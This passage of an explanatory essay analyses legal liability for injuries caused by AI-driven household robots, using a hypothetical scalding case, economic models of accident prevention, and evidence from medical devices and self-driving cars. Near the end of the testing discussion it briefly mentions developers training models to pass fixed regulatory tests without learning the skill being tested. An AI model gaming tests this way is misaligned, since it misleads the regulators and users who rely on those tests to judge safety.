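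The taskforce also discusses cases where several parties' breaches together cause one injury, although no single breach is necessary or sufficient. The claimant may then need to show only that a breach "materially contributed" to the damage. This could help Anna if the developer's training, the integrator's instructions and poor sensors together led the robot to the wrong pot. It may not help with the missing instruction, which had only a 43% chance of preventing the burn, because she would still have to prove that its absence probably contributed. English courts sometimes find it enough that a defendant increased the risk of harm, but they have largely confined that exception to asbestos diseases.

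The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, is reviewing the Act. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) called the Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. According to the commission's *Product liability* page, the consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027. The commission provisionally proposes to count software and AI systems as products however a company supplies them. It also proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect, with some sharing of risk, where the evidence is exceptionally difficult.

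These changes would bring British law much closer to EU law and let Anna sue the developer without proving negligence. The commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to pass a law. Until it does, Anna could have a product claim against the developer if she were burned in Paris, but probably not if it happened in London.

### Making an insurer pay first

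Britain already has a simpler scheme for self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people it injures. Victims must show that the vehicle at least partly caused the accident, but they do not have to prove a defect or carelessness. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the carmaker. It can also pay a victim less if the victim's own negligence contributed to the accident.

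If an owner has altered the software without permission or knowingly skipped a safety-critical update, the insurer can refuse to cover the owner's injuries. It must still pay other victims, though it can try to recover that money from the owner. The scheme covers only vehicles that the government has recognized as able to drive themselves safely. The government plans to introduce its full approval system in the second half of 2027, so there is little experience of the scheme in practice.

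A similar rule for household robots would help Anna. The robot's insurer would pay her $380,000, after deducting 5% for her own fault, and would then argue with the integrator and the developer about the model. She would not need to hire an expert to run thousands of replays. The insurer could more easily afford one, and might already have handled similar claims.

The premium need not be high. Ten scalds across 50,000 robots cost $80 per robot, or $16 a year if a robot lasts five years. The insurer would also have to cover its own expenses and other injuries, though it could recover some of its payments from the companies. But a bad update could produce hundreds of claims at once, so insurers might limit how many robots running the same model they cover.

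Compulsory insurance would be harder to enforce for household robots than for cars, because the police can check a car's number plate against a database of insurance policies, but nobody registers a household robot. A government could instead require the integrator to include several years of insurance in the price, but whoever owned the robot after that might let the cover lapse. Motor insurers in Britain fund a body that compensates the victims of uninsured drivers, and a robot scheme would probably need something similar. Legislators would also have to define which machines the scheme covered, since a robot vacuum cleaner and a humanoid that can lift a pot of boiling water both move around a home on their own.

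## Calculating whether liability makes robustness testing pay

Liability compensates people like Anna, and it can also give firms a reason to prevent further burns. In economists' basic model of accidents, a firm takes a precaution when the precaution costs less than the liability it avoids. A firm that expects to pay for only part of the harm may therefore skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent.

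### The economic model of accidents

Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, sets out the standard version. A firm spends an amount x on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability p(x) of an accident, which would cause harm h. Society does best when the firm chooses the x that minimizes

x + p(x)h

In theory, strict liability and negligence lead a firm to take the same care. Under strict liability, the firm pays for both its care and the harm, so the level of care that is cheapest for the firm is also best for society. Under negligence, the court requires that same level, and the firm pays for the harm only if it falls short, so complying is cheaper.

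The rules differ in how much activity they encourage, such as how many robots the integrator sells. With the question-and-heat check, each robot costs $45 in building, testing and delay, and still causes an average of $16 in scalds. Under negligence, an integrator that has fitted the check doesn't pay the $16. Suppose a buyer values the robot at $50 more than all its other costs. The sale goes ahead and leaves the buyer and the integrator $5 better off together, but guests $16 worse off. Under a no-fault rule, the price would have to cover both the $45 and the $16, a total of $61, so the buyer would not buy.

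Shavell points out that negligence has the same weakness for any precaution a court can't easily include in the standard of care, such as research. Weil wants strict liability to encourage these precautions, which include some robustness testing, such as an open-ended search for failures nobody had thought of.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks scholars such as Weil exaggerate this weakness. Courts can find it careless to sell a product at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. That argument applies better to a dangerous frontier model than to a household robot, because no jury would find it careless to sell a robot over $16 of expected harm.

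### How much of the harm the firm must bear

In the fleet used earlier to test the robot's design, ten scalds cause $4 million of harm. The check costs $2.25 million and prevents $3.2 million of that harm, so society gains $950,000. Whether the integrator also gains depends on s, the share of the harm it ends up paying for.

| Rule | Integrator's cost without the check | Integrator's cost with the check | The check pays for itself if s is above |
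|---|---|---|---|
| No-fault liability | $4m × s | $2.25m + ($0.8m × s) | 70% |
| Defect rule that excuses a robot with the check | $4m × s | $2.25m | 56% |
| Negligence, if leaving out the check was careless | $4m × s | $2.25m | 56% |
| Negligence, if the integrator reasonably expected very few scalds | Nothing | $2.25m | Never |

The first threshold is 2.25 ÷ 3.2, because under no-fault liability the check saves the integrator from paying its share for eight scalds. The second is 2.25 ÷ 4, because under the defect rule the check also excuses it from paying for the two scalds that still happen. A defect rule can therefore give a firm more reason to fit a safeguard than a no-fault rule does, at least if courts would look for that safeguard.

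The 56% figure assumes that an integrator without the check pays for all ten scalds, even though two would have happened anyway. This is realistic if nobody can tell which two, since every victim can show an 80% chance that the check would have prevented their injury. If a court can tell from the logs that the sensor would have failed in two cases because of steam, those two victims lose on causation. The check then saves the integrator its share of only $3.2 million, and the threshold returns to 70%. Ramakrishnan notes that courts often relax the proof of causation when the carelessness is clear, which would keep the threshold closer to 56%.

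The thresholds also assume that the integrator bears the $1 million cost of owners' delay, because buyers pay less for a robot that interrupts them. If buyers don't consider the interruptions before they buy, the check costs the integrator only $1.25 million, and the thresholds fall to 39% and 31%.

Suppose that only half the victims claim and that the integrator pays 60% of each successful claim, so it bears 30% of the harm. The check would save it $960,000 under no-fault liability and $1.2 million under the defect rule. Both are far below $2.25 million, so the integrator leaves the check out. Even if it could ignore owners' delay, a 30% share would fall just short of the lower threshold.

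Legal costs somewhat strengthen the incentive to test. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar that victims receive. If the integrator spends 50 cents on lawyers for every dollar it pays out, its $1.2 million bill becomes $1.8 million, which is still not enough to make testing pay.

The same thresholds determine whether the integrator should test for the problem. Suppose there is a 50% chance that its robots confuse pots, and that otherwise they scald nobody. If the integrator bears all the harm under a no-fault rule, a test that reveals whether the robots confuse pots is worth up to $475,000, because half the time it leads the integrator to install a check that saves $950,000. If the integrator bears 80% of the harm, the test is worth up to $155,000. Below 70%, the test is worth nothing to the integrator, because it would not install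 the check even after a bad result.

### Why firms bear too little of the harm

The assumption that half of victims claim is only an illustration, but there are good reasons why some would not. A guest may not want to sue a friend, or may blame the host without realizing that the robot misread the order. Litigating a small injury often costs more than the claim is worth. Shavell describes an extreme case in which a precaution costing a hundredth of the harm would prevent it entirely, but the firm doesn't take it because no victim would find suing worthwhile.

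The 60% share is a more complicated problem. In Shavell's model, dividing damages by fault does not weaken incentives, because each party expects the others to be careful and would bear the whole loss if it alone were careless. In practice, owners sometimes give careless orders, and the developer may be at fault too. When that happens, the integrator can expect to pay only part of the damages.

A firm may also be too poor to pay for all the harm it causes. For example, an integrator with $20 million in assets loses no more from a bad update that causes $200 million of burns than from one that causes $20 million. Suppose that testing its updates costs $300,000 and cuts the chance of the $200 million disaster from 2% to 1%. Testing would reduce the expected harm by $2 million, but under no-fault liability it would save the integrator an average of only $200,000. Since that is less than the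 cost of testing, the integrator would not test.

Under negligence, robustness testing might pay for itself. If a court would excuse an integrator that had tested, the test removes the integrator's whole expected loss of $400,000, which is more than the test costs. This is one reason Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for accidents large enough to bankrupt a developer. He also warns that a firm already facing ruin may take bigger risks to try to earn enough to survive, and neither rule fully prevents that.

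An indemnity shifts the cost to another firm, which is harmless if the firm that pays can do the testing or insist on it. But if a small integrator has promised to cover every claim against the developer, the developer saves nothing by training its model to ask which pot the user means. The integrator would benefit from that training but can't do it. It could ask for test results before signing, though a large developer may refuse.

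Liability insurance has a similar effect if the insurer ignores testing. If the premium is $80 per robot with or without the check, the integrator would spend $45 per robot on the check and get no discount. If the insurer can verify that the check works and lowers the premium to $16, the integrator saves $64 per robot on the premium. Shavell expects insurers that cannot observe a firm's care to offer only partial cover, so that the firm still bears some of the loss. But if the integrator had to pay a quarter of every claim itself, it would bear at most 25% of the harm, well below either threshold.

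The developer's position differs because one test could protect many integrators' customers. Suppose it supplies ten integrators, each with a fleet like this one. For $1.5 million, it could test and retrain the model, preventing a tenth of the fleets' combined $40 million in harm. If the developer bears 20% of the harm, it saves $800,000. Each integrator, bearing 50% of the harm from its own fleet, saves $200,000. No single company would save enough to justify paying the full $1.5 million, although the work would prevent $4 million of harm.

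The ten integrators could contribute $150,000 each and all be better off, but one that refused would still get the improved model. The developer could avoid this by adding $150,000 to the price of every licence. It would then have to convince integrators that the test was worth paying for, while a rival might offer an untested model for less.

### Whether liability punishes firms for discovering risks

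Ramakrishnan argues that liability can discourage a firm from investigating its own products. Test reports can help a victim prove what caused the injury. They can also show that the firm knew about the danger, which makes punitive damages possible. In other industries, regulators often counteract this by requiring tests and disclosure, but he sees no comparable system for AI development.

The fleet figures show how this could happen. Suppose the integrator's robots do confuse pots but the company hasn't tested for this. Under a defect rule, it expects to pay 30% of the harm, or $1.2 million. If it tested the robots, found the problem and changed nothing, the test report would help more victims win and might lead to punitive damages. Say this doubles its expected bill to $2.4 million. The integrator would then fit the check, which costs less at $2.25 million. But that is $1.05 million more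 than it expected to pay without testing, so a firm that anticipates this will choose not to test.

The best reply is that courts can hold a firm responsible for what a reasonable test would have revealed, as the federal appeals court did in the *Borel* asbestos case. If a court treats an integrator that didn't test its robot as though it had known about the fault, not testing also costs the integrator $2.4 million. The integrator then saves money by testing and fitting the check, if the test costs less than $150,000. This reply is much weaker for the poorly understood risks of frontier models that most concern Ramakrishnan, because nobody may be able to show what a test would have found, as in the *Valentine* implant case.

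Testing can also help a firm defend itself. Adam Raine's family is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the teenager to kill himself. Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI's response relies on its "thorough testing" of the model. The family alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety evaluation into a week. No court has decided whether the testing was adequate, but both sides evidently expect it to matter. A firm that had done no tests would be in a worse position than OpenAI.

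Another possible answer is to hold firms liable without proof of fault, which would make the test reports less useful to victims. Ramakrishnan thinks this would solve only part of the problem at best, because evidence that a firm knew of a danger could still bring punitive damages and larger awards for pain. A firm would also have even more reason to avoid keeping records that linked its product to an injury. For example, a developer might let anyone download a model instead of running it on its own servers, where logs would make it easier to prove that a particular attacker had used it.

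That last objection is weaker for robots. Anna can show without a log that a robot poured boiling water on her, so a no-fault rule would remove much of the integrator's reason to avoid testing. The developer would still have a reason to avoid it, because the log may be the only evidence that the model chose the pot.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that injures someone and has not discovered and disclosed the incident, or taken reasonable steps to do so. He also proposes penalizing developers that have not hired independent experts to look for such risks. In the fleet example, a penalty of more than $1.05 million for not looking would make ignorance the more expensive choice. But he doubts that changes to liability alone would be enough.

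### Making manufacturers pay when nobody was negligent

*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) sets out the manufacturer residual liability rule in an economic model. If only the operator was careless, the operator pays. If only the victim was careless, the victim bears the loss. If both took reasonable care, the manufacturer pays. Parisi confirms in *Liability or no liability?* that this applies even without a defect or malfunction. If both were careless, the rule can follow any of the usual approaches, including dividing the loss between them.

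Shavell argues that when courts cannot easily assess a precaution, such as safety research, only a firm that pays for the remaining accidents has a reason to spend the right amount on it. Guerra and colleagues call this research a durable precaution because a safer algorithm keeps protecting people after the manufacturer has paid for it, whereas an owner has to be careful every time.

Their model expresses the total cost as

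(wz/r) × p(x, y) × L + wx + zy + r

Here w and z are the operator's and the victim's activity levels, x and y are their levels of care, p is the probability factor for an accident, L is the loss and r is the manufacturer's research spending. The operator's care is multiplied by how much the robot is used, but research is a single cost. At the best r, another dollar of research prevents one dollar of expected harm. In this formula, doubling research halves the expected harm, so the best research spending equals the expected harm that remains. The formula was chosen partly to keep the mathematics simple, so it should not be used to set an actual research budget.

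The rule should also make safer robots cheaper. A careful owner pays nothing for a guest's burn and may have no interest in a heat check. But if the integrator has to cover the scalds, the price of a robot without the check includes $80 of expected liability. With the check, the price instead includes $41, made up of $25 for building and testing and $16 for the remaining scalds. Delays cost the owner another $20, but the total of $61 is still less than $80, so the owner is better off with the safer robot.

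Owners might still use their robots too much, because they would not pay for accidents that happen despite reasonable care. Guerra and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could charge for use. If each robot carries one hot item a day for five years, the remaining $16 comes to just under one cent per item. They argue that passing incentives from owners to manufacturers would be harder, because owners cannot easily judge how safe a robot is.

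A manufacturer would also have a strong reason to keep good logs, since it would not have to pay if it could prove the owner was careless. The logs could help Anna, but excusing the manufacturer in those cases might also weaken the incentive to test. If courts found the owner careless in four of the ten scalds, the integrator would bear 60% of the harm, which is too little to justify the check. The model assumes that owners will be careful to avoid liability, and busy hosts may not be. In the original boiling-pot case, the rule could leave Anna with a claim against a host who cannot pay, unless she could still bring an ordinary defect claim.

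In 2020, Shavell proposed a different rule for automated vehicles, under which the liable party would pay damages to the state. Both sides would then bear the full loss and have a reason to limit risky activity. Guerra and colleagues object that victims would have little reason to sue if the state kept the money. Their own rule has not been tried anywhere, and it assumes competitive markets. It also treats the manufacturer as a single firm, so it does not address how the developer and the integrator should share the cost.

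### Comparing ways to encourage testing

No single remedy deals with every reason why firms test too little.

| Remedy | Unclaimed injuries | Firms too poor to pay | Reward for not looking | Tests that help many firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher or punitive damages | Help, if the amount is right | Do not help | Can make it worse | Help only a little |
| Compulsory insurance | Helps only if it makes claiming easier | Helps, up to the policy limit | Helps if insurers demand tests | Helps if one insurer covers many fleets |
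| Defence for passing set tests | Does not help | Helps if the tests are affordable | Helps for the faults those tests cover | Helps if developers can use it |
| Direct regulation | Helps | Helps | Helps for required tests | Helps if it covers developers |

Shavell's formula for higher damages divides the harm by the probability that the injurer has to pay for it. If half the victims claim, each successful claim should be worth $800,000 instead of $400,000. If the integrator pays 60% of each claim, it would then bear 60% of the total harm. That is just enough to justify the check under the defect rule, but not enough under no-fault liability.

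Punitive damages rarely follow this formula, because courts reserve them for serious misconduct. Courts are more likely to punish a firm that found a danger and ignored it than one that never looked. A firm that fears huge damages but doesn't know how much care a jury will demand may also be too cautious, for example by making its robot ask about every cup and towel.

Compulsory insurance is most useful for start-ups with few assets. An insurer could refuse to cover a household robot until it had seen how the robot handled ambiguous orders, and an insurer covering several fleets that run the same model might pay for one shared test itself. However, requiring firms to buy insurance does not make insurers examine their testing. If insurers charge every integrator the same premium, the requirement could weaken the incentive to test for firms that would otherwise have risked their own money.

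Firms would probably respond fastest if passing set tests gave them a legal defence. At a 30% burden, complete protection from claims would be worth up to $1.2 million to the integrator, so it would be willing to spend $300,000 on the tests. It would then have no financial reason to fit the heat check unless the tests required it. ISO's 2020 test methods do not cover instructions that could refer to either of two objects, so a defence based on them would leave Anna without compensation. A safer version would protect the firm only from punitive damages, and only for faults that the tests were designed to find.

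Direct regulation does not depend on whether victims sue or the firm could pay them. Shavell notes that it can cost more to administer, because regulators have to check firms that never hurt anyone, while courts act only after an injury. Regulators may also know less than the firm or the victims about how accidents happen. A rule requiring the heat check would produce the $950,000 gain if the fleet would otherwise scald ten people. If the number were six, the check would cost $330,000 more than the harm it prevented.

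Ramakrishnan concludes that frontier AI developers need a legal duty to investigate risks, with independent experts or officials checking their work. A similar duty for household robots would probably be better than requiring a particular sensor. A regulator could require tests with ambiguous and dangerous orders before sale and after major updates, and let liability influence which safeguards firms choose. The regulator would need to change some of the test kitchens regularly and without notice, or developers could train their models to pass the test without learning to ask which pot the user means.

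## Checking whether liability has made firms test more

No study appears to have measured whether the threat of lawsuits makes robot companies test how their machines interpret instructions. Household robots are too new, and few companies publish what they spend on testing. The best evidence comes from aircraft, cars, vaccines and medical devices, and most of it measures accidents, patents or new products rather than testing.

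### Whether more lawsuits have meant fewer accidents

American product liability expanded rapidly in the 1970s and 1980s. If liability makes products safer, accidents should have fallen faster as lawsuits multiplied. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) reviewed the main studies and found little sign that they did.

Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on product claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. The rate of fatal accidents had been falling since at least 1950, but it fell more slowly after 1970, when strict liability began to apply to the industry. The slowdown is only limited evidence that liability failed to make aircraft safer, because accident rates often level off once manufacturers have made the easiest improvements.

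Lawsuits over the childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987, although the vaccine stayed essentially the same.

John Graham compared the growth of carmakers' liability with road deaths between 1950 and 1988 and found no measurable effect on deaths. He also studied five safety problems in detail, including the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, which could explode in a collision. Concern for reputation and pressure from regulators did most to make the manufacturers act. Graham thought all five improvements would eventually have happened without liability, although lawsuits may have made some of them happen sooner.

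Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, associated the limits that American states placed on lawsuits between 1981 and 2000 with about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, not counting road accidents. One possible reason is that lower liability costs make medicines and safety equipment cheaper. But the result covers many kinds of lawsuit, and one type of reform was associated with more deaths.

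Polinsky and Shavell argue that companies already have reasons to make products safe, because customers avoid dangerous ones and regulators forbid some of them. They do not conclude that liability has no effect, but they credit it only with the safety it adds beyond this, which they think is often too little to justify the legal costs.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that a few inconclusive studies are a poor reason to doubt a whole body of law. They consider aircraft and vaccines unusual products because much of what makes a plane safe also keeps it in the air, and because biology and drug regulation limit how far a company can redesign a vaccine. They also point out that Graham judged that liability contributed to most of the improvements he studied.

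Their most direct evidence is a 1983 study by George Eads and Peter Reuter, who interviewed executives at large firms. Product liability influenced design decisions more than regulation or reputation did, but the firms often couldn't tell from it what to change. Polinsky and Shavell had excluded studies of this kind because they record what executives say rather than how many people get hurt.

Goldberg and Zipursky also doubt that publicity and regulation would work as well without lawsuits, since lawsuits often lead to the news stories that alert customers and officials. The Center for Justice & Democracy's *Fact Sheet* lists car defects that lawyers uncovered before the federal regulator knew about them. The Center campaigns against limits on lawsuits, but Goldberg and Zipursky's point is plausible, and it makes it hard to answer Graham's question of which pressure was "necessary".

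In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell replied that their critics had not cited a single study in which product liability reduced accident rates. That criticism is fair, but most of the studies in question used national accident figures, which could easily hide a modest benefit. The dispute is therefore largely about which side has the burden of proof.

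Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning suggests that liability should matter more for household robots than for cars. They expect liability to improve safety most when a product is weakly regulated and not widely sold, and the United States has no mandatory standard for AI-enabled home robots. They also think the case for liability is stronger when the victim is not a customer. For example, a pizza shop loses business if its pizzas poison people, but probably not if its delivery van hits a pedestrian.

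Anna falls somewhere between the two. She did not buy the robot, but few people would buy one that scalds their friends, and a video of one accident could reach many potential buyers.

### How owners respond

Liability can also change how carefully owners behave. A 1994 federal law ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used that cut-off to estimate how owners' losing the right to sue affected accidents. According to Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013), the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%, mostly because people flew somewhat less and changed the kind of flying they did.

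The planes had left the factory 18 years earlier, so this result is very weak evidence about whether manufacturers test new designs less when they face fewer claims. It supports making careless robot owners bear part of their own losses. It is not a reason to leave a guest like Anna uncompensated, because she could not have decided to use the robot less.

### Effects on research and new products

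Studies of research spending bear more directly on testing. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. They estimated that liability raised research spending relative to firm size by 15% at average liability costs, but reduced it when liability was very high. Because the study compares different firms in one period, part of the link may run the other way, with inventive firms selling riskier products and attracting more claims. Much research spending also has nothing to do with safety.

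*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) provides the best recent evidence. It tracks when 45 leading medical device firms applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell new products from 1995 to 2020. When a firm faced mass litigation over a type of device, it became about 40% less likely to apply for approval of another device of that type. The litigation lasted about seven years on average. Competitors selling the same type of device also became less likely to apply, by about half as much.

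The slowdown ended soon after the litigation and did not spread to other types of device. Patenting did not fall, so the firms apparently kept inventing while they held back new products. Legal advice may explain some of the delay, since lawyers often tell companies to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit in case the change looks like an admission.

Devices that firms introduced during or after litigation also seemed safer. They led to fewer reports of problems, and deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of those reports. Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device, so lower use could explain some of the fall in reports. For this reason, they also searched medical device patents for words such as "safe", "failure" and "error". The share of patents that dealt with safety rose during litigation and returned to its earlier level afterwards.

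This is probably the strongest evidence that lawsuits direct engineers' attention to safety, although patents don't measure testing. If robot companies behave the same way, a wave of claims over scalding injuries might lead them to work for several years on how robots handle ambiguous orders. An integrator that nobody has sued may do much less of this work.

Lawsuits also depend on what people can find out. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let manufacturers of about 100 types of medical device report some problems to a database that the public could not see, and it received 5.8 million reports. Galasso and Luo found that publicly available reports made litigation more likely, but hidden ones did not. Records of a household robot's misreadings are normally private too. If owners keep correcting a robot with "no, the other one" and only the integrator's servers record it, lawyers will not notice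 the pattern until somebody gets hurt.

### When suppliers withdraw

The same two economists found a much more harmful effect in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019). In 1990, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, Vitek, went bankrupt after its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied the plastic. Other suppliers feared similar claims, and many stopped selling materials to implant makers.

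Galasso and Luo compared implant patents with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants because those had caused the lawsuits. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. American firms cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. Congress exempted most material suppliers from liability in 1998, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

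A model developer could end up in DuPont's position. If robots bring in a tiny part of its revenue but could expose it to large claims, it may refuse to supply robot companies. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where this might happen, because the harms are hard to predict and many of the firms are start-ups that could go bankrupt. The component-parts rule reduces this risk by protecting a developer whose model is sound. But the developer still has to pay lawyers to prove that the model is sound, and if it withdraws from the market, it will not test its model on robots.

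### What car companies changed after crashes

The self-driving car companies made several safety changes after serious accidents. The dates give some indication of what prompted them.

| Change | What came shortly before | Lawsuits by then |
|---|---|---|
| Uber stopped all its road tests on 19 March 2018 | The Tempe crash, the previous night | None |
| Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, at lower speeds and with two employees in each car | Pennsylvania officials authorized the tests; Arizona's governor had suspended Uber's tests there in March | Uber had settled with the victim's husband and daughter in March |
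| Cruise withdrew all its driverless cars on 26 October 2023 | California suspended its permits two days earlier | No settlement or verdict |
| Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they behave after a collision | A federal safety investigation began in October | No settlement or verdict |
| Tesla began using a cabin camera to check drivers' attention in May 2021 | Widely reported crashes, and criticism from federal accident investigators | Several claims, but no verdict over a fatal Autopilot crash |
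| Tesla strengthened its attention warnings on about two million cars in December 2023 | A federal investigation that began in August 2021 | Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal crash six weeks earlier |
| Tesla had stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing by February 2026 | A state order in December 2025 that threatened its licence to sell cars | Tesla had lost *Benavides* in August 2025 |

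Cruise is the clearest example of a regulator forcing a change. In San Francisco, a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, in part because, according to the state, the company had withheld video of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, citing cost and competition.

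Some months before the Tempe crash, Uber had reduced its test crews from two people to one. It had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. Uber reversed both decisions before it resumed testing, and before any official ordered it to. Publicity and the need for official permission probably both influenced Uber, but outsiders cannot judge how much the undisclosed settlement did.

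Tesla's decision to drop the Autopilot name is the hardest to explain. California's motor vehicle department accused Tesla of misleading advertising in July 2022, three years before the verdict, but Tesla kept the name until it had lost both in court and in the state's case. The state order is the likelier cause because it came with a deadline and a penalty that would have stopped sales.

Regulators therefore seem to have prompted more of these changes than courts did. But comparing dates tends to favour regulators, because a regulator can suspend a permit within weeks, whereas the *Benavides* verdict came more than six years after the crash. A company that expects to be sued may improve its product long before a jury hears the case, and a list of dates would not show why it did so.

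### Whether large verdicts make firms drop safety features

In its brief supporting Tesla, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls the *Benavides* verdict an "innovation tax" and predicts that manufacturers will abandon new safety technology. The brief cites court decisions, news articles about automatic brakes and warning labels, a history of seat belts, and a law review article on large punitive awards, but its list of authorities contains no study of companies removing safety features after a verdict.

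The modern seat belt dates from 1959, and, according to the brief, federal law required seat belts in all new cars by 1968. This history is evidence that regulators can spread a safety feature quickly, but not that liability prevents companies from inventing one.

There is better evidence for a milder version of the claim. The 40% fall in new devices shows that litigation can delay products, including some that might have been safer than those already on sale. The implant study shows that fear of liability can remove a supplier from a whole market. In *Products Liability and Economic Activity*, Joanna Shepherd found that many state limits on product liability increased production and the number of businesses and jobs. But a larger industry is not necessarily safer, and none of these studies examined whether firms removed safeguards from products they kept selling.

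In January 2026, Tesla stopped offering Autopilot's automatic steering as a standard feature on new cars in the United States and Canada. Fear of liability probably doesn't explain the change, because Tesla kept selling Full Self-Driving, a more ambitious product, by subscription. The change also gave customers a reason to pay for that subscription, and it came a month after the California order.

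The medical device results suggest a more realistic worry for robots, which is that an integrator facing scalding claims might postpone its next model for years, even if that model asks better questions. It could avoid some of this delay by sending the improvement to existing robots as an update, though its lawyers might worry that people injured later could use the update as evidence against it.

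### Evidence from robot makers

Google DeepMind has published the most relevant tests by a company that supplies robot models. It released the first version of its ASIMOV benchmark in March 2025, five months before the *Benavides* verdict, so the verdict cannot have prompted it. The company may have expected liability in general, but it also had customers to reassure and researchers interested in the problem. No maker of household robots appears to have published how often its finished product asks for clarification when an order is ambiguous.

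Agility's recent safety work is about collisions. Claims Journal reports that the company's Digit 5 humanoid detects people nearby and can stop or sit down to avoid hitting them. It also uses lights and sounds to warn people before it moves. An Agility executive gave a commercial reason for the design, saying that a warehouse cannot surround each of 150 robots with plexiglass walls. Polinsky and Shavell describe this kind of market pressure, which would exist without lawsuits.

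The best-known internal dispute concerns physical force. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in November 2025, alleging that it fired him for raising safety concerns. He says he warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleges that Figure weakened a safety plan after showing it to investors. Figure denies the allegations and says it dismissed him for poor performance.

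If Gruendel is right, the prospect of injury claims was not enough to protect the company's safety plan. His lawsuit might still encourage other firms to take such warnings seriously, because a written warning from a head of safety would be damaging evidence after an injury. The lawsuit would be much less useful to Anna, because his complaint is about how hard a robot can hit someone, and a robot can deliver the wrong pot without using much force.

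### What insurers and investors ask for

Insurers could require tests even if courts have not yet ruled on a robot that misread an order. So far, more insurers seem to be limiting their exposure than requiring tests. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, including one for bodily injury. A robot's language model generates text and plans, so an insurer might argue that this exclusion applies to Anna's burn. An integrator without insurance for such injuries would have more reason to test, provided it had enough money to lose.

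Ian Stewart, a defence lawyer writing for CLM, a publisher for the insurance claims industry, says many policies neither include nor exclude injuries caused by AI. Insurers call this "silent AI" cover. He reports that a few insurers sell dedicated AI policies but that most companies seem to think their existing cover is enough. He expects this to change after the first large verdicts over home robots.

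Stewart advises manufacturers to keep records of rigorous safety tests and to warn buyers that a robot may misinterpret commands. People in the liability business rarely discuss misread instructions this directly, but the advice is not evidence that manufacturers have followed it. No insurer appears to have published a discount for robots that pass tests involving ambiguous instructions.

Companies that sell shares to the public must also tell investors about their main risks. Tesla, for example, has said in its annual reports that it generally self-insures against product liability claims over its vehicles. But nearly every manufacturer warns investors about product liability, and investors can't tell from a standard warning whether the company has tested anything.

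The size of a possible claim may be more informative. According to Claims Journal, Agility is going public through a merger and had revenue of about $1.8 million in 2025, with an operating loss of $140 million. A burn like Anna's would cost such a company about 22% of its annual revenue but only 0.3% of its operating loss. A company at that stage probably worries more about losing customers and investors after one accident than about paying the damages.
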